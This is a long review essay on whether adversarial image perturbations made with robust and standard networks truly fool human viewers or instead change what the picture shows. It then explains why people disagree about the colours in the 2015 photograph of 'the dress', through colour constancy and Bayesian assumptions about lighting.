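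But a change of 20 levels is easy to see, and an L2 limit of 30 allows enough change to draw something new in the picture. L2 is based on the sum of squared changes, and two photographs are typically 132 apart, so a change of 30 is (30/132)² ≈ 5% of the squared difference between them. That is enough to replace 5% of the picture, a patch about 51 pixels square, if the patch differs from what it covers as much as two photographs usually differ. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 warning from Tramèr and colleagues that above an L2 size of about 20, anyone can change what people see by pasting in a target object, without using a network. The effect on people's answers is large either way, but its size doesn't show whether those answers are mistakes.

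Wichmann and Geirhos wanted a tiny perturbation that could make people see any easily recognised picture as any chosen object. Gaziv and colleagues come close to doing this for any picture and any target, but not with a tiny perturbation.

### Why standard networks sway people a little but not a lot

A difference in sensitivity between the two tasks explains much of the apparent conflict between the standard network's failure and the paired comparisons, in which perturbations from standard networks swayed people at ε = 2. Suppose that a perturbation shifts the balance of evidence towards "cat" by 0.15 standard deviations of the viewer's internal noise. In a choice between two versions of one omelette, neither version starts with an advantage, so the shift moves the answers from 50% to 56%. Now suppose that the viewer must name the animal in a clear photograph of a dog, where the evidence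 for "dog" leads by 3 standard deviations. The same shift raises "cat" answers from about 0.13% to 0.22%, a change too small for any experiment of this kind to detect.

Gaziv and colleagues attacked a single standard network, whereas Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six at once, which makes the perturbation depend less on any one network's peculiarities.

An older experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patches of noise to look like human faces. People online saw each picture for at least a second, without a mask, and sorted it into one of two categories. One set of alterations followed the 2018 method by attacking 14 standard networks at once. On the faces, a root mean square change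 of about 2 levels was enough to change the networks' classifications, but people's answers barely changed even at 28 levels, which is more than in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues. Attacking many standard networks together is evidently not enough to make people rename what they see, at least for faces. The difference in tasks is probably the larger part of the explanation, though nobody seems to have run both tasks on the same pictures.

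Yuan and colleagues also found that a standard network can be a good guide to what people will see if it is fitted to brain recordings. They fitted the internal features of one of the 14 networks to recordings from 22 face-selective cells in a monkey. Then they altered human faces until the fitted model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces produce. With the largest alterations, people called these pictures monkeys 64% of the time, compared with at most 14% for blurring, noise and other untargeted damage.

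This was the hardest of the three changes, and the only one in which the fitted model worked better than simply blending the image towards a picture of the target. Blending alone turned noise into a human face 94% of the time. Human and monkey faces also have a similar layout, unlike dogs and crabs, so this change was smaller than the ones Gaziv and colleagues attempted. Still, the result suggests that robust training is one of several ways to find the features people use.

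### Cells that respond to changes nobody notices

Guo and colleagues had a more direct reason to think that robust networks would be useful for designing perturbations. They attacked a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where activity indicates which object is in view. They fitted a robust network to the responses at 21 recording sites and used it in place of the cells to compute a perturbation for each site. They then showed the monkey the perturbed pictures for 100 ms each and used the new recordings to improve the fit. The attacks became much stronger as they repeated this procedure over six days.

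To compare cells with networks, the team divided the change in each site's response by the normal spread of its responses to different photographs. By this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the units of two robust networks. The measurement understates the cells' sensitivity, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients, while those on the cells used only a model of the cells.

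A tiny perturbation, with an L2 size of roughly 2.5 to 4, was enough on average to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. At an L2 size of 10, the perturbed pictures drove the sites to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for pictures from the most preferred class, but they usually did not look like members of that class.

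Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that recognition seems so stable when the cells behind it are not. They suggested that recognition may be less robust than everyone assumed, or that some mechanism corrects the cells' errors when the brain combines their signals. The experiment with nine buttons supports the first suggestion, but its perturbations had an L2 size around ten times that needed to reverse a single site's preference, so the second could well be true too.

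Recent recordings help explain how a cell could change its response without the viewer noticing. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from three monkeys, typically at about ten sites at a time. They used a robust network to compute perturbations meant to raise one site's activity without affecting the others. In three examples, the target site's response rose by 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations on average, while its neighbours mostly stayed close to their usual level. For two of the three sites, the average response to the perturbed pictures was higher than the response to any unperturbed one. Such a narrow change could easily have no effect on a decision that draws on millions of cells.

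The 2025 team then targeted combinations of sites. The intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change in other directions. It was nearly as strong when the monkeys saw eight crops of one scene in sequence, each for 180 ms, to imitate eyes moving around a photograph. The researchers found the perturbations nearly imperceptible but did not test whether the monkeys, or any people, saw the pictures differently. The model also predicted that no single pattern would work when added to every photograph, so each perturbation had to suit its picture.

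These experiments used only robust networks, so they don't show how much the robust training contributed. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince, Wang and colleagues, which found that robust networks gave stronger control of cells than standard ones.

### Better classifiers as guides to human vision

If perturbations work on people by changing features that people use, it matters whether networks rely more on those features as they improve. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Adversarial Alignment*, using 283 networks from the preceding decade. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found the smallest L2 perturbation that changed a network's answer. They then compared where the perturbation fell with a map of the parts people had marked as important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

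More accurate networks took larger perturbations to fool (rank correlation 0.70), but those perturbations overlapped less with the parts of the picture that matter to people (correlation −0.53). For a network that classified 79% of photographs correctly, the correlation between the perturbations and maps of those parts was 0.38. For the most accurate network, at almost 90%, it was −0.15, so its perturbations tended to avoid those parts. Robust networks were a partial exception because they took large perturbations to fool and had moderate overlap, but they were relatively inaccurate. Linsley and colleagues got the best combination of these properties by training networks to use the same parts of the picture as people. A ResNet-50 trained this way was 14 percentage points more accurate than a robust version and had some of the robust version's resistance. Attacks on it tended to distort the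 object itself.

Linsley and colleagues did not show the perturbed pictures to anyone, so their results don't establish that the most accurate networks of 2023 were poor guides for an attack on people. The human maps also record only where people look for evidence, not what they look for, so a smudge on a dog's nose can overlap with the map perfectly without suggesting a cat. There is also some evidence against that conclusion. In this sample, perturbations of self-attention networks overlapped less with the human maps than those of convolutional networks, yet people in the 2023 bias experiments were at least as responsive to perturbations from self-attention networks.

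Robust networks predict people's choices better than standard ones do, but still unreliably. Reznik and colleagues designed pictures to make pairs of robust networks disagree. The four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because every answer agreed with exactly one of the two networks, but none scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where one network had the same category boundaries as people, that network scored about 86%, which is roughly how well the majority answer of other viewers predicted each person's choice. Agreement stayed near chance even on pictures that people classified unanimously and on answers that they marked as certain.

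Reznik and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of robust training, which constrains a network's classifications only for images close to ordinary photographs. Their pictures came from an image generator and lay well outside that range, where nothing in the training ensures that the network's category boundaries match people's. This explanation also fits the earlier results of Gaziv and colleagues, who trained their most effective network for perturbations of size 3 and then used it for perturbations of size 30. They noted that success so far beyond the training limit was not guaranteed. The method worked on average, but the later experiment shows that a robust network can fail badly on pictures chosen to expose its errors.

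### Perturbations that help people see

Talbot and colleagues used the same method in the opposite direction, to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. They flashed photographs of 16 kinds of animal for 17 ms each to 62 people. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% with a perturbation of L2 size 20, with larger gains on difficult pictures. Three ordinary image enhancements, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic correction, made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed the pixels more. Two of the three researchers behind the nine-category experiment also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

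This improvement is also evidence about the harmful perturbations, because a perturbation that only covered up or damaged the object could make people worse at recognising it, but not better. The improvement suggests that robust networks capture some of the features people rely on, though part of it may come from removing distractions. In one enhanced photograph of an antelope, the buffalo in the background had almost disappeared.

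The team then tested whether such pictures help beginners learn to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy-looking and precancerous colon tissue. The L-WISE groups began with easy, enhanced pictures, and both the enhancement and the selection of easy pictures were phased out during training. The enhancement started at an L2 size of only 8 and halved with each block of trials. The final test used unaltered pictures. Accuracy was 60% on moths, compared with 47% in a control group, and 47% on skin lesions, compared with 38%. Guessing would give 25% on either task. Across the three tasks, the L-WISE groups' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than the control groups'. Their training also took 20% to 23% less time for the same number of trials.

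Some of the benefit came from choosing easier pictures, so the team tested picture selection and enhancement separately. Enhancement alone raised accuracy to 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions, nearly as much as both together. It helped less when the enhanced pictures were shown in random order. People had therefore learned something from the perturbed pictures that carried over to unaltered ones.

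Talbot and colleagues warn that the method can also mislead learners. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. Most of the pictures used to train the network showed pale skin, so enhancement might make every melanoma look more like one on pale skin, and learners could pick up the same bias.

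## Was the viewer fooled, or did the picture change?

Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error whenever it differed from the label of the starting photograph. But people can often recognise parts of a new animal in the perturbations. If a perturbed photograph of a dog now shows pointed ears and a cat's muzzle, a viewer who says "cat" may be describing the picture correctly.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who claims to have fooled people with a perturbed photograph of a dog. If most people with plenty of time to look still call it a dog, then it still shows a dog, but the perturbation has fooled few of them. If most of them call it a cat, the perturbation has clearly changed what they see, but it may have done so by turning the picture into one of a cat, in which case they are right.

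### Three standards for one picture

The usual standard for a correct answer is the label of the original photograph. If an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog towards "cat", the correct answer is still "dog" however the picture now looks, even if the attacker has replaced every pixel with one from a photograph of a cat.

We can avoid that absurdity by letting unhurried viewers decide what a picture shows. If they say "cat" about the altered picture, it shows a cat. The drawback is that unhurried viewers as a group can never be wrong. A viewer can still be wrong by disagreeing with that group or by answering in a hurry.

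Another option is to go by the object that was in front of the camera. That was a dog, so the people who look at the picture could all be wrong. The photograph of the dress also has a correct answer by this standard, because the actual dress was blue and black. The object usually matches the original label, though labellers can make mistakes, such as calling a wolf a dog.

The table applies each standard to the main experiments.

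| Experiment | Original label | Unhurried viewers | Object photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming cats and dogs after a brief look | Wrong answers are mistakes | Mistakes, if unhurried viewers still see the original animal | Mistakes |
| Choosing the more cat-like of two omelettes | No correct answer | The majority's choice is correct by definition | No correct answer |
| Naming animals altered with robust networks | Mistakes | Probably correct | Mistakes |

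Some of the pictures by Gaziv and colleagues began as random noise, with no object and no original label, so they can be judged only by what viewers say they see.

### Viewers in a hurry

Elsayed and colleagues raised the objection that the perturbations in their own brief-exposure experiment might have changed the pictures rather than fooled the viewers. They answered that the perturbations generally didn't change what people with no time limit called the pictures. The correct label had therefore stayed the same, and people who got it wrong after a brief look had been fooled.

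Elsayed and colleagues had thin evidence that the class of the pictures hadn't changed. They invited readers to look at the examples in the paper, and they surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture, a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an experiment without a time limit, which is a better check. People named 86.5% of the adversarial cats and dogs correctly, which supports the claim for most pictures. But this is an average, so a few pictures could still have really changed. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat, not used in the experiment, that already looked rather like a dog. After an attack with ε = 8, it looks more like one, even when viewed for a long time. A stricter analysis would count hurried mistakes only on pictures that unhurried viewers reliably get right.

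Even so, the evidence suggests that the hurried viewers were mistaken. They named the wrong animal whether the perturbation pulled them towards "dog" or merely hid the cat. The aeroplane trials don't help settle this, because the experimenters forced the mistake in those.

Elsayed and colleagues acknowledged that their answer doesn't work for people with unlimited time, because there is no slower group to supply the correct label. They wrote that anyone who wants to fool such people will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans", but they didn't propose one.

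Veerabadran and colleagues avoided the problem by asking their omelette question, which has no correct answer. Unhurried viewers do choose the version perturbed towards "cat" more often, which could mean that it really is more cat-like, but their 52 to 48 split at ε = 2 is weak evidence for that.

### Viewers with time to look

For the pictures made with robust networks, it's more likely that the picture changed. People's error rates stayed about the same between 100 and 800 ms, so looking longer didn't correct their mistakes. Most answers also named the animal the researchers had chosen, and damage to the picture would not produce that agreement. The evidence is incomplete, because 800 ms is still a limited viewing time and the timing test used smaller, untargeted perturbations. Asking people to name the same pictures with no time limit would settle the question.

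If they too said "cat", the remaining disagreement would be about definitions. "Cat" correctly describes what the picture looks like but not which animal the photographer saw, and a skilfully retouched photograph would mislead people in the same way. Gaziv and colleagues asked participants for the category that best described the image, so people who said "cat" probably answered correctly. The researchers' main conclusion, that small changes to an image can move people's answers from one category to another, holds whether or not those answers count as mistakes.

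### Do perturbations contain real evidence?

So far the perturbation has been either harmless noise or a visible piece of another animal. It could also contain real evidence for "cat" that people barely notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are vulnerable because they rely on such evidence.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. Let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y, and robustly useful if that remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

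useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

The faint pattern of dots in the earlier example of cats and dogs is useful, but an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using them.

To test whether such features predict the class, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training photograph towards another class and relabelled it as that class. A dog perturbed towards "cat", for example, was labelled "cat". To people, the photographs looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on them, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did this with the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and with a selection from ImageNet.

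| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Each photograph perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| All photographs of a class perturbed towards the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The bottom row is the most striking because, if all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. To do well on real photographs, it has to learn something from the perturbations that also occurs in real cats. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that traces of robust features may have helped a little in the random version. They also cite an attack that fools networks without using features found in real images, so the theory doesn't cover every perturbation.

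If the theory is right, a person who leans towards "cat" may be responding sensibly to real evidence, but that evidence can still mislead. An attacker can add a texture that usually goes with cats to a photograph of a dog, and the texture can mislead viewers because it is normally a reliable sign of a cat. The theory therefore explains how a competent viewer could be swayed, but it doesn't imply that the picture now shows a cat.

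It's also unclear how much people use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is too coarse or because they can't grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. The small bias at ε = 2 could mean that people pick up a little of this information, or that the perturbations also contain weak traces of features people ordinarily use. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

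Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that non-robust features are generally useful. They made sets of pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them in several ways. They measured each network's accuracy as a percentage of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, training with class labels gave 88% for robust features and 65% for non-robust ones. When the network instead learned to remove noise from pictures, and only a simple classifier on top used the labels, the figures were 86% and 14%.

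Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. If they are right, people should respond only weakly to perturbations from standard networks, because people learn about objects in many ways besides labeling photographs. The experiments on people match this prediction, though Li and colleagues didn't test people themselves.

### Changes that people see and networks miss

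The usual attack changes the network's answer but not people's. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite failure, in which people see a new class and the network keeps its old answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network trained to ignore small changes still reads it as a 3.

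To make such pictures automatically, the researchers took a digit and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then copied over as little of the difference as seemed necessary. One researcher also edited digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 102 on the 0 to 255 scale), the automatic method succeeded on 37% of the digits and hand editing on 88%.

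The team tested these pictures on a network mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change within the limit of 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, including the failed attempts, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the labels people gave them only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even where that label no longer described the picture.

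Robust training made this problem worse. On the automatically altered digits that had changed people's answers at this limit, a standard network matched people's answers 51% of the time, and five robust networks matched them between 8% and 27% of the time. A network can ignore these changes and still do well on the test collection because the collection has gaps between different digits. Goodfellow's closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, so ignoring changes of up to 0.4 causes almost no trouble with the digits in the collection, but people can also read digits that lie in the gaps.

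To guarantee that the class stays the same, a better distance measure would have to put every picture of a 3 closer to any given 3 than every picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because you could use it to label any new picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. So a limit on perturbation size can't by itself guarantee that a picture's class hasn't changed.

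The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using one of size 22. Random noise of the same size left both animals easy to recognise. Nobody would say that a person who sees the pineapple is mistaken, although the original label is still "goldfinch". The evidence in such cases clearly favours the view that the picture changed.

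### Labels that no longer fit

Some labels stop fitting even within the limits that researchers routinely use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used the answers of three team members to estimate how people would do on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs attacked at ε = 8. The three had averaged about 64% on the 2,629 that fooled the network. If people would get the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be

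(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

The attack targeted the network, so one that targeted people might lower their accuracy further. The team projected that the accuracy of ever larger networks would also level off near 90%. They concluded that a perfect score is impossible because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

To find those pictures, they used answers from the three people and GPT-4, a 2023 model. They called a picture valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. Leaving them out raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

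This rule is reasonable for grading networks, but it can't show whether an attack fooled people. If an attack misled every viewer, the team would discard the picture as invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues call their pictures invalid in the main text but present them in a caption as a sign of "brittleness in human visual perception".

The viewers had no time limit, so when most of them chose the same wrong class as the network, the picture had probably changed. Their answers were wrong only in relation to the original photograph. Other invalid pictures showed no clear object, because the attack had spoiled them without making them look like something else.

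Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a similar effect from a 2024 lecture. He showed the audience two pictures that had fooled a strong defended network at ε = 8, with a short list of possible answers. Most people chose the same answers as the network, calling a perturbed house a road and a perturbed sea a mountain. Fort questions whether such cases should count as failures of the network. His demonstration shows that such pictures exist but not how common they are, since it used only two chosen pictures and the short list may have made the new answers easier to accept.

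### Right about a picture that nobody can read

Borji, in July 2026, took the original-label standard to its extreme. An ordinary attack keeps the change small and makes the network's answer wrong. His attack requires a large change and keeps the answer right:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε_l, with the network's answer unchanged

Each step raises the network's confidence in the original class. If the picture is then closer to the original than ε_l, the method moves it back out to that distance. On CIFAR-10, Borji tested changes up to an L2 size of 16, which is a root mean square change of about 74 levels out of 255. The network still gave every picture its original label, with almost complete confidence.

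Five people tried to name the pictures in a pilot with 260 judgements.

| L2 size of the change | Network correct | People correct | People who chose "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 78% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% |

Each row is based on only 12 to 40 judgements, but the fall is too large to be due to chance. People did about as badly with random noise of the same size, so the pilot doesn't show that the computed pattern is especially hard for people to see through.

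Judged by the original label, the network is always right and people are nearly always wrong. But the attacker knew that label and adjusted the picture until the network gave it, so much of what the network responds to may come from the attack rather than from a faint trace of the object. Tests on other networks support this. With larger photographs and larger changes, a second network gave the original label for at most 10% of the pictures. The better reading is that people are right to say they can't tell what the object is.

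Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how wide a range of pictures a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise and altered it until the network was at least 90% confident of the class. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, they estimated that the resulting pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10. Even the most robust networks they tested accepted a far wider range of pictures than the photographs covered.

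The comparison exaggerates how much the networks differ from people, because a cat photograph with a little noise added still looks like a cat to a person, whatever the noise. People therefore accept many more pictures as cats than just real photographs. But these networks also label static as a cat, which people don't do, so a network's confidence is a poor guide to what a picture shows.

The robust networks that Reznik and colleagues set against one another predicted people's choices no better than chance, so robust networks can't replace human judges either. To find out whether a perturbation has changed a picture's class, researchers have to ask people about the altered picture itself and give them time to look.

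## Why do people disagree about the dress, and can such pictures be made to order?

We can rely on unhurried viewers to settle what a picture shows only if they agree. Viewers disagreed about the photograph of the dress, which spread online in February 2015, even when they looked at it on the same screen. Most vision scientists think they disagreed because they made different assumptions about the lighting. Using this idea to make new pictures that divide viewers tests it more strictly than explaining an existing picture does. Two teams have done this, Wallisch and Karlovich (2019) in *Disagreeing about Crocs and socks* and Witzel and Toscani (2020) in *How to make a #theDress*.

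### Discounting the light

For each of red, green and blue, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is a product:

light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × proportion reflected

Suppose a white shirt reflects 90% of red, green and blue light, and bluish shade supplies 50 units of red, 60 of green and 80 of blue. The eye receives 45, 54 and 72 units. A pale-blue shirt that reflects 45% of the red, 54% of the green and 72% of the blue sends the eye the same mixture under white light that supplies 100 units of each. A viewer can't tell the two cases apart from the shirt's light alone.

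People see a white shirt as white in both sun and shade, an ability called colour constancy. The visual system estimates the colour of the light and in effect divides it out, usually without the viewer noticing. The correction can be large. *Color constancy in real-world settings* shows people's own belongings under daylight and four coloured lights, and points out that isolated patches of the same object would often get different colour names.

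The visual system has to use the rest of the scene to estimate the light. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* describes one clue that helps people tell a white scene in red light from a red scene in white light. Red objects reflect red light well, so they become brighter under it, whereas an object's brightness varies little with its colour under white light.

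### A photograph that leaves the light undecided

Cecilia Bleasdale photographed the blue and black dress with her phone in an English shop on a winter afternoon, because she planned to wear it to her daughter's wedding. In the photograph, the cloth's pixels are pale blue, the lace's pixels are brown, and the background is bright and yellowish.

One interpretation is that the dress hangs in the shade in front of a bright background. Shade is dim and bluish, so when the visual system discounts it, the cloth looks white and the lace gold. The other interpretation is that strong, warm light falls on the dress itself. When the visual system discounts that light, the cloth looks a deeper blue and the lace black.

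The colours in the photograph fit both interpretations unusually well. Daylight ranges from bluish to yellowish, and Gegenfurtner, Bloj and Toscani (2015), in *The many colours of 'the dress'*, found that the colours within the dress closely match this range. The blue could therefore come from the cloth or from the light, and so could the yellowish tint of the brown. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, found that a single line through colour space captures 86% of the variation in the dress's colours. The average colour of the background lies close to the same line, so it doesn't help viewers much to tell the colour of the dress from the colour of the light.

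Tests with altered versions of the photograph support this account. When researchers shifted all its colours around the colour circle, making the cloth pink, for example, people agreed on the colours. The disagreement also disappeared when researchers replaced each colour with its opposite, which made the lighter part yellowish and the darker part bluish. Those colours still lie along the daylight range, but a bluish shadow can no longer explain the tint of the lighter part.

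Colour isn't enough by itself, however. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, cut the photograph into squares and scrambled them, which reduced the difference between 24 people who saw white and gold and 24 who saw blue and black. Witzel and Toscani interpret this to mean that a picture has to look like real material before viewers will make assumptions about the light on it.

Scientific American's *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other* describes how researchers at Newcastle University tried to recreate the ambiguity with the real dress. They photographed it under a diffuse, cool blue light and a direct, warm gold one. Some people saw the result as white or very pale blue with golden-brown lace, and others as blue with black lace.

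### How a small difference between viewers becomes a large one

Bayes' rule shows how two people can see opposite colours even if their priors, or starting assumptions, differ only slightly. If there are only two possible lights, the rule is

final odds = prior odds × strength of the evidence

In an example with invented numbers, Anna's visual system favours bluish light over warm light by 60 to 40 before she looks at the dress, while Ben's favours warm light by 60 to 40. When they look, each sees the colours that fit whichever light is then more probable.

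| Evidence for bluish light | Anna's final probability of bluish light | Ben's final probability of bluish light | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 60% | 40% | Anna: white and gold; Ben: blue and black |
| 2 to 1 | 75% | 57% | Both: white and gold |
| 100 to 1 | 99.3% | 98.5% | Both: white and gold |

In the top row, the picture fits both lights equally well, so what Anna and Ben see depends on their priors. In the bottom row, the evidence is strong enough to outweigh those priors. Most scenes contain plenty of evidence about the light, so Anna and Ben could go through life without discovering that their priors differ. They would be surprised to find out, because each sees a definite colour and has no sense that the odds were only 60 to 40.

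### Changing the evidence in the picture

Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015), in *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, asked 1,401 people to complete the sentence "this is a ___ and ___ dress". They classed 57% of the answers as blue and black, 30% as white and gold, 11% as blue and brown, and 2% as something else. The answers of the 313 people who had never seen the photograph before were similar to everyone else's. Differences between screens can't be the main explanation, because 53 of the participants saw the photograph on the same calibrated display in a windowless room and still disagreed.

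Among people who saw one of the two main colour combinations, the share who saw white and gold rose as Lafer-Sousa and colleagues enlarged the picture and fell when they blurred it. They suggest that fine detail gives clues about the fabric that favour white and gold. But people had to scroll down the two largest versions from the top, where the dress is lighter, so they may have formed an impression before seeing the rest.

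Clear lighting cues had a much larger effect. The team cut out the dress, put it on a model and placed her in a scene with obviously warm or cool lighting, tinting her skin and hair to match. The pixels of the dress stayed the same. Under warm light, 64% of the people who had seen white and gold now saw blue and black. Under cool light, 80% of those who had seen blue and black now saw white and gold. The Bayesian account predicts these switches when the evidence about the light is strong, though a sizeable minority didn't switch.

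Witzel and colleagues point out that part of this effect could be colour contrast, since almost anything looks bluer against yellow. They made two pictures in which contrast would work against the expected result. One showed a woman wearing the dress in shade in front of a sunset, and the other showed her in sunlight in front of a dark cave. People still tended to see white and gold in the shade and blue and black in the sun, so their interpretation of the scene affects the colours they see independently of contrast.

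### Does the assumed light decide the colours?

The largest survey of what people assumed about the lighting is Wallisch (2017), *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*. It had 13,417 participants, 8,084 in a first round that began in March 2015 and 5,333 in a second a year later. People who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to have seen white and gold. The groups differed by about 20% in the first round and 40% in the second. People who assumed natural light were also more likely to have seen white and gold than those who assumed artificial light.

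Wallisch also looked for a source of these assumptions. Early risers get more daylight, which is bluer than the light of incandescent bulbs, so they might come to expect bluish light. Self-described early risers did see white and gold more often than people who said they stayed up late, and the proportion fell gradually from "strong larks" to "strong owls". Those who stayed up late were more likely to assume artificial light. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had also asked about sleeping hours, but found only a slight trend that was not statistically significant.

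These surveys can't show whether people's assumptions about the light came before or after the colours they saw. Someone who sees a white dress with a blue tint may conclude afterwards that it must be in shadow. To test whether the assumption affects the colours, Witzel and colleagues showed 20 people one of their two unambiguous pictures before the original photograph. People who had first seen the dress in shade were more likely to see the original as white and gold (correlation 0.52). This suggests that an assumption about the light can change the colours people see, but with only nine people in one group and eleven in the other, the groups may have differed from the start.

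It is less clear whether this assumption about the light is a lasting trait. In another experiment by the same team, 31 people adjusted the colour of a disc to match the dress, then to match the light they thought fell on it. The bluer they judged the light to be, the yellower they saw the dress. The correlation was −0.39, or −0.72 without statistical outliers, some of which may have come from people who matched the background light by mistake. The participants also adjusted a disc until it looked grey. If some people always expect bluish light, they should choose a bluer grey and see a whiter dress, but the correlation between the two was only −0.02.

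Witzel and colleagues conclude that people interpret the light in this particular photograph differently, but need not differ in the light they generally expect. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simplest explanation based on fixed priors. With 31 people, the true correlation could be as strong as about −0.37. A person's preferred grey on a screen may also be a poor measure of the light they expect in a shop. In the example of Anna and Ben, the 60-to-40 preference could equally come from a habit of many years or from the last picture they saw.

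Everyday surroundings could still form such habits. In *Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference*, Skelton, Maule and colleagues (2024) had people in cities and remote rainforest wear cameras in daily life. The colours in view varied most between blue and yellow in every place, but the amount of this variation differed from place to place.

Researchers have also looked for causes in the eye. *Explaining #theShoe based on the optimal color hypothesis*, a paper about another ambiguous photograph, cites studies that link the colours people see in the dress to pupil size and to the density of a yellow pigment in the retina. Wallisch considers the pigment effect too small to explain the full range of answers, and cites a twin study that attributes about a third of the variation to genes. These influences are compatible with the explanation that people assume different lighting,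 since a small difference in the eye could determine which of two almost equally plausible interpretations a person sees.

### Which colours do most people see?

Researchers don't agree on which answer is the most common. Besides the large surveys, the table includes figures from Jonauskaite et al. (2018), the 31 people Witzel and colleagues tested, and 52 young adults Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues tested in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* (2018).

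| Study | Blue and black | White and gold |
|---|---|---|
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 57% | 30% |
| Jonauskaite et al. | 48% | 38% |
| Feitosa-Santana and colleagues | 29% | 40% |
| Witzel and colleagues | 25% | 34% |
| Wallisch, first round | 27% | 59% |
| Wallisch, second round | 31% | 56% |

The two smallest studies are too small to show much about which colours most people see. The large ones differ by far more than chance would explain. Image size may account for some of the difference, because Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed the photograph at 36% of its original size, which favours blue and black. But the size effect they estimated is small. Among people who saw one of the two main combinations, it would raise the white-and-gold share from about 35% to 41% at full size, which is still a minority.

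The questions in the two surveys also differed. Wallisch asked people to recall what they first saw, whereas Lafer-Sousa and colleagues asked what they saw at the time of the survey. In both studies, changes of perception were associated with ending up seeing blue and black, so first impressions should include more white and gold. That can't be the whole explanation either, because when Wallisch and Karlovich showed people the photograph in 2019 and asked for its colours, about 60% still answered white and gold. They describe this as a broad replication of both earlier surveys, but it matches only one of them.

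The remaining possibility is that the participants differed. One study mostly used paid online workers and the other recruited volunteers through social media and popular science articles, but neither shows that this mattered. Each percentage is best treated as a result for one group looking at one version of the photograph.

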